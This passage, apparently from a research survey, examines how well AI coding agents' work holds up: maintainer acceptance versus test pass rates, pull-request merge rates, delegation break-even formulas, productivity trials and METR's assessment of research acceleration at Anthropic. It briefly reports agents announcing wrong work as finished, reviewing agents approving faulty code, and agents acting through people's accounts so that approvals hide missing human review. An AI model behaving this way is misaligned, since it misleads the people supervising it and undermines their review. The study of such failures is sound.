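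The original program gives the right output for any input, but the agent still has to think of the inputs that would expose its mistakes, which probably explains some of the near misses. The scores may also be somewhat too high, because the source code of many of these programs was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI found that models solved some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed others they had apparently memorized, which suggests that memorization was not the main factor in the scores.

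### Test results compared with human help

A person can also help before or during the work. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of help on 20 large tasks, which would take an expert more than 16 hours on average. With "self-correction", the agent received the results of outside tests after each attempt and could make up to three attempts in total. With "plan", a person gave the agent the main steps in advance, without any code. With "interactive", the agent could ask a person for guidance up to three times.

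| Kind of help | GPT-5.3-Codex, solved | GPT-5.3-Codex, time | Claude Opus 4.6, solved | Claude Opus 4.6, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 9 min | 16.7% | 18 min |
| Self-correction with test results | 40.0% | 27 min | 55.0% | 44 min |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 11 min | 58.3% | 15 min |
| Interactive human help | 45.0% | 26 min | 58.3% | 40 min |
| Plan and interactive help | 50.0% | 22 min | 61.7% | 35 min |

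Self-correction using test results alone more than doubled the first model's solve rate and more than tripled the second's. A human plan added only 2 to 3 percentage points more, and the best combination of human help was only 7 to 10 points ahead of self-correction. These results don't support the abstract, which describes the gains from self-correction as marginal and those from human help as much larger.

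The plan saved the agent time because the agent needed only one attempt. But the times don't include how long the person spent writing the plan, so they don't show which method is faster overall.

As in BOBA-Bench, further repairs sometimes broke working code. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all existing features working on 95% of tasks after its second attempt but on 90% after its third, while GPT-5.3-Codex improved from 95% to 100%. There were so few tasks that each of these changes amounts to one task.

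### Where there is nothing to check against

In all these cases, someone had already decided what the right result was. The puzzle has fixed rules, C has a standard and decades of tests, and each MirrorCode task has a working program to copy. BOBA-Bench's hidden tests come from developers who had finished the same features years earlier. On a new product, people often have to decide what the right result is while the work is under way.

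The blog post *The tests are the code now* (2026) rightly points out that when people leave a requirement out of the tests, the agent has nothing to correct it. In the earlier shipping example, the shop's owner has to decide whether an order of exactly 50 euros qualifies for free delivery, because no test suite or reference program can settle it. The post also argues that such omissions are why agents fail, so that writing tests becomes the real programming. That is too strong as a general explanation, since Carlini's agents kept breaking features that their tests covered.

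When a task is ambiguous, an agent could ask for clarification, but Snorkel AI reports that agents don't do so consistently. Some requirements are also unknown to everyone at the start, such as those behind the defects in Foresight-SWE, which the original developers and reviewers missed.

Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarizes a review of Carlini's compiler by Chris Lattner, the engineer known for the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift language. Lattner was generally impressed, and concluded that designing and maintaining software become more important as AI automates the writing of code. A compiler is a favourable case for automation because most of its behaviour was settled long before the agents started.

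## Whether code that passes its tests would be accepted

Hidden tests check only what code does. A project's maintainers also have to read the code and modify it later, so they sometimes reject a change that works.

### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR (2026) measured how often this happens. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from pytest and the documentation tool Sphinx, reviewed 296 agent-written changes to their own projects. Five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the changes for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged when the issues were new. Without knowing who had written each change, they either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave a main reason.

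The maintainers accepted only 32 of those 47 human changes (68%), all of which the projects had already merged. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's changes, the adjusted rate is 34 / 68, or 50%, meaning they accept the agent's changes half as often as the merged human ones.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate on the hidden tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment. At the adjusted rate, maintainers would reject a little over 40% of the changes that pass the tests, which the study's summary rounds to "roughly half".

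The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 15 and 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human changes, which are already in their projects. If that made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being ready to merge. About 85% of the human changes were at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every change that met this standard, the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points. So about two thirds of the rejected changes that had passed the tests needed more than minor fixes.

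### What the maintainers objected to

Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't properly fix the issue, because it broke other code, or because it was badly written or ignored the project's standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for not properly fixing the issue, even though all of these changes had passed the hidden tests.

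Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing changes didn't solve the problem. They accepted Claude Opus 4's changes hardly more often than 3.7's, though more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but maintainers liked its code much less.

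It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The results also differ among the three projects.

| Project | Maintainers | Gap, after adjustment | Growth of the gap per year |
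|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 points | −12.1 points |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 points | 21.4 points |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 points | 23.7 points |
| All three | 4 | 24.2 points | 9.6 points |

With a single reviewer for pytest, its large gap may reflect that person's standards as much as the project's.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the hidden tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. Neither figure is precise, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

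### Whether the result applies to newer agents

METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while people usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers were judging old issues and couldn't run their projects' automated checks. They also had to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

The study also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the hidden tests. Audits have found many SWE-bench tests that reject good work, so this assumption could understate agents' performance. But when the maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes, covering 27 issues, they found valid work on only one issue.

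The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and as of 16 November 2026 METR's *Notes* list no repeat with later models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote for projects they look after. For each task, the maintainer listed "blockers", which a change must satisfy before merging, and other qualities that were desirable but not required. Tests and a language model grade each solution, and one that misses any blocker scores zero.

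Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in June 2026, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These scores may be slightly too high. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, such as by looking up a solution.

A blocker can be very specific. In one task, the agent had to write a function that prints warnings to the standard error stream and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line but printed the rest directly to the same stream. Users would see no difference, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there.

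The published FrontierCode scores don't show how many rejected solutions worked correctly, so we can't use them to determine whether the gap has narrowed since METR's study. Senior SWE-Bench reports both how many solutions work and how many also meet its standards for design and taste. Adding those standards disqualified far more of GPT-5.5's solutions than Claude Fable 5's. No maintainer made those decisions, but the results suggest that the gap persisted into 2026 and still varies greatly between models.

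### How often projects merge agents' pull requests

GitHub projects merge agents' work far more often than METR's maintainers accepted it. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) counted 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Projects had merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging, and left the rest open. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which leaves out open pull requests, reports merge rates of 76.8% for agents and 82.8% for people.

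The merge rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for GitHub Copilot. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), Codex opened 21,799 of the pull requests, so the overall average mostly reflects its results. The other four agents together had a merge rate of only about 51%. Decisions on Codex's pull requests were also the fastest, with a median of under an hour, compared with 9 hours for Devin and 13 for Copilot.

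Merge rates also vary with the kind of change. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found rates of 84.0% for routine upkeep, 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance improvements. Agents may be better at upkeep and documentation, or maintainers may check that work less strictly. The same study gives Copilot a merge rate of 68.0%, compared with 43.0% in the larger count, so the rates depend heavily on which pull requests researchers include.

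Most of these figures are for 2025, when agents were weaker and fewer people used them. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to over 40% in September.

### Why merge rates can mislead

Merge rates count only the changes that somebody submitted. Suppose an agent writes 100 changes, of which 50 are good. One user opens a pull request for each, and the project merges the 50 good ones, for a merge rate of 50%. Another user tries out the same changes first and throws away 40 of the bad ones, so the project merges 50 of 60, or 83%. The gap between Copilot's and Codex's merge rates is about as large, so differences in how users screen changes could in principle explain much of it.

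Acceptance also depends on where people submit the changes. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers 349,156 pull requests, up to May 2026, that changed files defining cloud servers and networks. Some developers had submitted agents' work under their own names, leaving traces of the agent in the commits. Projects merged 87.4% of these pull requests, compared with 78.9% of human ones. But within the same repository, these pull requests were merged 4.0 percentage points less often than human ones. Developers must therefore have submitted such work mostly to repositories that merge nearly everything.

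When a pull request openly came from an agent, maintainers merged it 8.4 percentage points less often than a human change of the same type in the same repository. Maintainers may distrust work with an agent's name on it, or developers may check work more carefully before submitting it under their own names.

Whether a pull request is accepted can depend more on the project's attitude to agents than on the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that repositories that had accepted at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests merged 33% of agents' fixes for performance problems, while those that had accepted over 90% merged 84%. No property of the fixes that the study measured made as much difference.

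At the other extreme, some people submit an agent's output with little care. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. The number of such pull requests peaked in May 2026. A surge in careless submissions takes up maintainers' time and lowers the merge rate, even if agents are getting better.

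*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which projects merged pull requests written with Claude Code less often than pull requests the same developers wrote themselves. But the developers may have given Claude Code different kinds of tasks from those they did themselves.

Pull requests are sometimes rejected for reasons other than the agent's mistakes. Someone else may have fixed the issue first, or the reviewers may have lost interest. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research that found clear agent failures in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests.

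Code may also be merged without a person checking it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found visible signs of human participation in the review of only about 30% of agents' pull requests, almost the same share as for pull requests written by people in the same repositories. Of the agents' pull requests that received any review, 58% were reviewed only by agents. In the BOBA-Bench experiment, most reviewing agents accepted nearly all the wrong code they reviewed.

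### What happens after merging

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for later fixes to the files changed in pull requests merged in the first half of 2025, then had people and a language model judge whether each fix corrected a fault in the original change. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged changes and 2.3% of people's had received such a fix. In repositories with both kinds of change, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The same agent opened the pull request that fixed its change in about 70% of cases.

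These figures probably exclude most reverts, in which a project undoes a change completely, because the dataset labels reverts separately from fixes. They also exclude faults that take longer than a month to surface, as most of those in Foresight-SWE did.

Another approach is to measure how long the added lines last. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and ran 88 analyses. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works with less supervision, the result depended on the statistical method. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that projects changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But one commit often rewrites many lines at once. When the researchers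 grouped lines by repository to account for this, only 3 of the 22 still found a difference, no more than chance would produce.

Code written by agents can need more fixes and still last longer, since a fix may change only a few lines. The studies also cover different mixes of agents. Lines can survive because they are good or because nobody uses them, so survival is weak evidence of quality.

### Which faults a round of feedback would fix

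Users would notice many of the faults behind METR's first two reasons for rejection, such as an unfixed bug or a feature that no longer works. They wouldn't notice poor style or broken conventions, at least until these slow down later work or cause a mistake, as the split warnings in the C++ project could.

Feedback would probably fix most problems of style and convention, because a reviewer can see them in the code and say exactly what to change. For example, the comment "Use the new function for the whole message" would be enough to fix the warnings. General instructions also have some effect. The GPT models in SlopCodeBench wrote less tangled code when told to avoid overcomplicating it.

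Faults in behaviour are harder to fix through feedback. In BOBA-Bench, agents repaired fewer than half of their failures after one message naming the failing tests. A maintainer can give more detail than a test name, but first has to find a fault that the hidden tests missed.

In METR's progress ratings, about a third of the rejected changes that had passed the tests were at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. As a rough estimate, if one round of feedback fixed all of those and none of the others, the maintainers' unadjusted acceptance rate would rise from about 23% of tasks to 34%, still well below the 58% of tasks on which the agents passed the tests.

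## When handing work to an unreliable agent saves time

An agent can be worth using even if people have to throw away much of its work, as long as its successes save more time in total than its failures waste.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule, meant as an illustration, shows how good an agent has to be. Suppose a person could do a piece of work alone in T minutes. Handing it to an agent takes a minutes to write the request and r minutes to review the result. The agent's success rate, p, is the chance that the person accepts the result. If not, the person discards it and does the work after all, which takes another T minutes. Reviews also miss things, so let u be the chance of an undetected fault and D the time it costs later. On average, delegating takes

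a + r + uD + (1 − p)T

minutes. This is less than T when

a + r + uD < pT

A task that takes two hours by hand might take 10 minutes to describe to an agent and 30 minutes to review. If there are no undetected faults, the agent must succeed 33% of the time (40/120) to break even. If 5% of results contain an undetected fault that later takes up eight hours, the average time per request rises by 24 minutes and the break-even success rate rises to 53%. For a 15-minute task that takes 5 minutes to describe and 8 to review, the break-even rate is 87% even without undetected faults.

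| Work | Break-even success rate | Average result at p = 50% | Average result at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour request, no undetected faults | 33% | saves 20 minutes | saves 68 minutes |
| Two-hour request, undetected faults in 5% of results | 53% | loses 4 minutes | saves 44 minutes |
| 15-minute request, no undetected faults | 87% | loses 5.5 minutes | saves 30 seconds |

Even a perfect agent would save only 2 minutes on the 15-minute job. On the two-hour request, each success saves 80 minutes and each failure wastes 40, so an agent that fails half the time still saves an average of 20 minutes.

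Delegating longer tasks doesn't always save more time, because agents succeed less often on them. If the hazard rate is constant, pT (the agent's success rate times the time the task would take a person) is largest for tasks about 1.4 times as long as the agent's 50% time horizon, where the agent fails 63% of the time. Reviews also take longer when there is more to read. If a review takes a quarter as long as doing the work, the agent must succeed at least 25% of the time for delegation to break even, however long the task.

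After a failure, the person could ask the agent to try again instead of taking over. At p = 50%, letting the agent try the two-hour request once, then doing it by hand if the agent fails, takes 100 minutes on average. Repeating the 40-minute attempt until it succeeds would average 80 minutes if attempts were independent. But agents often fail the same request every time, so a second attempt is usually less likely to succeed than the first.

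The values of p and u depend on what counts as success. In a project with strict maintainers, p is the share of changes they would accept, which can be far below the share that pass the tests. People make mistakes too, so u should include only the faults that delegating adds. The rule counts only the person's own time, which assumes they have something else to do while the agent works.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives a similar formula for organizations deciding whether to build software with agents or buy it. The formula adds hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failure to the cost of writing and checking the software. Better agents may lower the cost of writing software, but it is an open question whether they also lower the costs of checking, maintenance and failure. If those costs don't fall, review will take up a growing share of the work.

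### Trials with and without AI

METR's trial in early 2025 is now mainly of historical interest. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster, as Willison noted at the time. More than half of them had never used Cursor, the main tool in the study, and Willison suspected that these tools take longer to learn than people expect.

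One participant, who works on the code of the discussion site LessWrong, described another cause in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. Some of the time the AI saved was spent repeatedly fixing the same small violations of the project's conventions. This time belongs in r in the break-even rule.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in a February update.

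| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 intervals include no change. The true speed-up was probably larger than the trial measured, because it missed many of the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

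One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. By the break-even rule, these are among the best tasks to delegate. Saving 18 hours on one task saves as much time as a 4% saving on 225 two-hour tasks, so leaving out a few such tasks can hide much of the benefit.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they mostly gave up on the slowest tasks, the trial's estimate of how long work takes without AI is too low. Others found it hard to report their time because they did unrelated work while an agent was running.

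METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. The numbers alone don't establish that conclusion, which depends largely on the likely direction of the bias and on what developers told METR. Those accounts may be unreliable, since people in the first trial misjudged their own speed.

Developers may still be able to tell which tasks suit AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would be much shorter with AI. They made these predictions before learning whether they could use AI.

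### Time saved on work people chose to delegate

Time savings can also be estimated from records of ordinary work, without asking people to give up AI. In another February study, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from January 2026, produced by seven of its technical staff. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. The researcher divided this estimate by the time the staff member actually spent, measured by adding up the ten-minute periods that contained at least one typed message. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

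Much like the break-even rule, the method adds nothing to the estimated output for rejected or abandoned work but still counts the time the person spent on it. These staff members therefore appear to have saved time even with the time spent on the agent's failures included. But the model tended to count work as successful when a user left without complaining, and it couldn't detect when someone undid the work in a later session.

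METR considers the figures a soft upper limit on the true gain. When the researcher compared the model's estimates with 34 made by people, the model's were typically within a factor of two to three and usually too high. Several staff members also estimated their own speed-up on the same work, and all their figures were lower than the model's.

Estimates of time saved can also overstate the benefit because people use agents for work they would otherwise skip. If someone spends an hour getting an agent to build a tool that would have taken ten hours by hand, the calculation gives a tenfold speed-up, even if the tool was barely worth the hour. For one staff member, such optional work made up about 47% of the estimated manual time in a sample of eight pull requests. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its estimates for the Codex repository, because engineers without AI would have built less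 or built it differently.

People also spend only part of the day working with an agent. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings. Those eight hours produce what would once have taken 20, a speed-up of 2.5. That figure assumes the extra coding is as valuable as the rest. If the researcher needs only the code that four hours used to produce, plus the same meetings, the work takes five hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.6.

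The person with the largest speed-up averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Someone who supervises several agents can save time on all of their tasks, but METR's trials could not measure this well because developers worked on one issue at a time. With only seven people, though, it is hard to tell whether running more agents caused the larger speed-up.

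### Comparing two models on the same task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November in which every participant used AI to do the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

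This design prevents developers from holding back the tasks that suit AI best, and nobody has to work without AI. But the 1.8 figure compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. The pilot also used just one task, which suits agents well because running the script shows whether a change made it faster. In this kind of work, the first improvements are often much easier to find than later ones, so a modest difference in the final result can correspond to several hours of effort.

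### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Helping one person finish a task faster may speed up the whole organization much less. METR tried to measure the organization-wide effect at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

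METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team, but not all, held this view.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

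METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. According to Brinsa, they estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

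Even if the poll were right, progress on models would not necessarily speed up as much as individuals' work. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and many experiments lead nowhere. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. If they skipped the least promising ones, the extra experiments are worth less on average than the ones they would have run anyway.

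The amount of code Anthropic produces is also an imperfect measure of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, although others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which may not be true, since agents' code in SlopCodeBench was much more repetitive than human code.

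Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning about Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. The published benchmark analysis alone is compatible with almost no acceleration or with a near tripling.

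The private evidence did change the impression left by Anthropic's public report in August, which said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

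### Why people gain from agents that fail long chains

An agent that usually fails a long chain on its own can still more than halve the time a project takes. Suppose a project consists of 20 two-hour requests, which would take a person 40 hours. An agent that succeeds on 95% of requests will usually fail at least one of them. But a person who spends 40 minutes writing and reviewing each request, and redoes the failed ones by hand, needs

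20 × (40 + 0.05 × 120) = 920 minutes

or a little over 15 hours. If the review misses half the failures and each of those later costs eight hours, the average rises to about 18 hours.

People can save more time by choosing which tasks to delegate. Suppose ten requests would each take a person two hours, and an agent has a 90% chance of success on five of them and a 10% chance on the other five. Writing each request and reviewing the result takes 40 minutes. Delegating all ten saves 200 minutes on average, while delegating only the first five saves 340. This choice can matter a great deal in practice, because real agents also tend to be reliable on some tasks and hopeless on others. Because people choose what to delegate, a high success rate in everyday use is weak evidence of how agents would do on the tasks people keep for themselves, as METR points out about its transcripts. A chained benchmark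 doesn't allow this choice, since the agent has to attempt every request.

A person who checks each result can also correct the agent before it builds on a mistake. Users who know the project can often give the agent much more information than the bare failure message in BOBA-Bench contained, such as which requirement the agent misread.

Someone who discards a failed attempt loses only the time spent on it. A researcher who tries ten ideas can drop nine and keep the one that works. When an agent works through a chain of steps unattended, nobody discards its failed changes.

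A model can fall short of the standard for an employee and still save its user time, as long as the user can recognize bad work quickly. This may be how AI can speed up research at Anthropic without being able to do the research alone. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

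Not all the time saved on individual requests turns into finished software. Malo and colleagues cite a study by Demirer and colleagues in which the gains associated with AI coding tools were smaller for whole projects and releases than for commits. The number of new applications rose without a matching rise in total use.

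## How much to trust an agent and where to check its work

A supervisor who has seen an agent complete ten requests in a row still knows little about how often it fails. An agent that fails 5% of its requests completes ten in a row 60% of the time, and one that fails 20% still does so 11% of the time. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 5%, the supervisor would need to see 59 successes in a row.

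Those successes would also have to be real. When an agent gets a request wrong without flagging the error, it usually ends with the same kind of message it writes for correct work. If an agent gets 95 of 100 requests right and reports all of them as finished, a supervisor who reads only the reports will count 100 successes.

Problems from the other five appear later, often somewhere other than where the mistake was made. In the household spending program described earlier, the monthly averages came out too low. The averaging function would look faulty, but the mistake was in the function that read the file.

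An agent's good record also applies only to the kind of work it is based on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends giving an agent more authority over one class of action at a time, without counting successes in one class as evidence for another. Results from Multi-step SWE support this caution, since Claude Fable 5.1 was the best model there at optimization but solved almost none of the version-upgrade chains.

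### How often to check

Checking an agent's work after every request catches mistakes early but takes time. If checks are infrequent, the agent can build on its mistakes. A simple formula illustrates this tradeoff. Let c be the time one check takes, q the chance that the agent makes a mistake on a request, and w the time it takes to redo one request. Suppose the user checks after every n requests, finds every mistake, and then has to redo the faulty request and all the later ones.

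Checking adds c/n minutes per request. A miss is equally likely at any point between two checks, so the user has to redo about n/2 requests on average. With a chance q of a miss, this adds q × w × n/2 minutes per request. The total is

c/n + qwn/2

The first part falls as n grows and the second part rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

n = √(2c / (qw))

If a check takes 10 minutes, 5% of requests contain a miss, and redoing a request takes 20 minutes, the best number of requests between checks (n) is √20, or about 4.5. The user should check after every four or five requests.

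The table includes the faulty request among those to redo, so the average number of requests redone is (n + 1)/2. Including it adds half a minute per request at every interval, so the best interval doesn't change.

| Requests between checks | Checking, per request | Redoing, per request | Total, per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 min | 1 min | 11 min |
| 2 | 5 min | 1.5 min | 6.5 min |
| 4 | 2.5 min | 2.5 min | 5 min |
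| 5 | 2 min | 3 min | 5 min |
| 10 | 1 min | 5.5 min | 6.5 min |
| 20 | 0.5 min | 10.5 min | 11 min |

The figure in the last row is too high because the formula counts some requests twice when two misses fall between the same two checks. Counting them once gives about 8 minutes. The exact interval matters little, since checking every three to seven requests adds at most half a minute compared with the best interval.

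Because of the square root, the interval between checks grows slowly as agents improve. The miss rate has to fall from 5% to 1.25% for the interval to double to nine requests. For requests as large as those in Multi-step SWE, where agents failed 65% of the time, the formula implies checking after every request.

c should include only the time a check takes regardless of how many changes it covers, such as the time to stop other work, start the program and try its main features. Reading each change takes about the same time whether the user does it now or three requests later, so it isn't a reason to wait longer between checks.

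Assuming that every later request has to be redone is pessimistic, because most requests that followed a silent miss in BOBA-Bench still passed their own tests. If only a quarter of the requests built after a miss have to be redone, the best interval between checks doubles to nine requests.

Damage that spreads is a reason to check more often. Cuadron and Gupta found that the odds of failing a request roughly double with each additional unnoticed mistake in the code beneath it. A longer interval between checks therefore means more new mistakes as well as more work to redo. Later requests may also be harder to repair, because they add workarounds for a fault that nobody has found. If each further request built on a miss takes 50% longer to redo than the one before, the interval that takes the least time overall drops to three requests, assuming the same 10-minute check, 5% miss rate and 20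 minutes to redo the first request.

Cuadron and Gupta advise users to run or try out the result of one request before making another that depends on it, so the checks don't have to be evenly spaced. In the spending program, a check right after the first request, which reads the file, would keep an error there from affecting the averages and the printed list. Checking that step only after the list is printed would be too late to prevent this.

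### How much review agents' work gets

Researchers know less about how people supervise agents day to day than about the agents. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), earlier research was mostly conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Records of real projects fill part of this gap, but they include only what people wrote down.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by agents, and 16% showed some sign that a person took part. In repositories that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind. But among the pull requests with any review, people alone reviewed 25% of the human-written ones and 8% of the agent-written ones. About a quarter of people's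 comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed style check, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work.

A maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, so people did read some of the 61%. But the study also counted remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where agents acted through people's accounts, so an approval under someone's name did not prove that the person had looked at the code.

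Several studies report that reviewers are under strain, but most of this evidence comes from what developers say.

- In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers linked the growing volume of AI-written changes to fatigue and to shallow or missed reviews, which leave problems for later. By 62% to 19%, they agreed that reviewing had become less of an opportunity to mentor the author.
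- Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, separates the work of checking AI output from the mental strain of choosing among many plausible suggestions. The article draws on eight sources, seven of them by practitioners, so it identifies common complaints without measuring how common they are.
- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger measurement by Zhong and colleagues. In 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

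An extra 11.8% per change is modest. The volume of changes probably adds more to the reviewer's workload, since an agent can write in minutes a change that takes a person half an hour to check. A tired reviewer also finds fewer mistakes in the same half hour, so the check is less effective than the interval formula assumes.

Teams have responded by limiting what reviewers must read. Gəruslu suggests small, well-defined requests, fixed review periods, and senior reviewers for changes that affect security or overall design. Some developers in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) work in teams that refuse pull requests of 500 lines or more, or that expect authors to review an agent's code before asking a colleague to. These measures shorten the review time in the break-even rule for delegating work.

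### How users watch an agent at work

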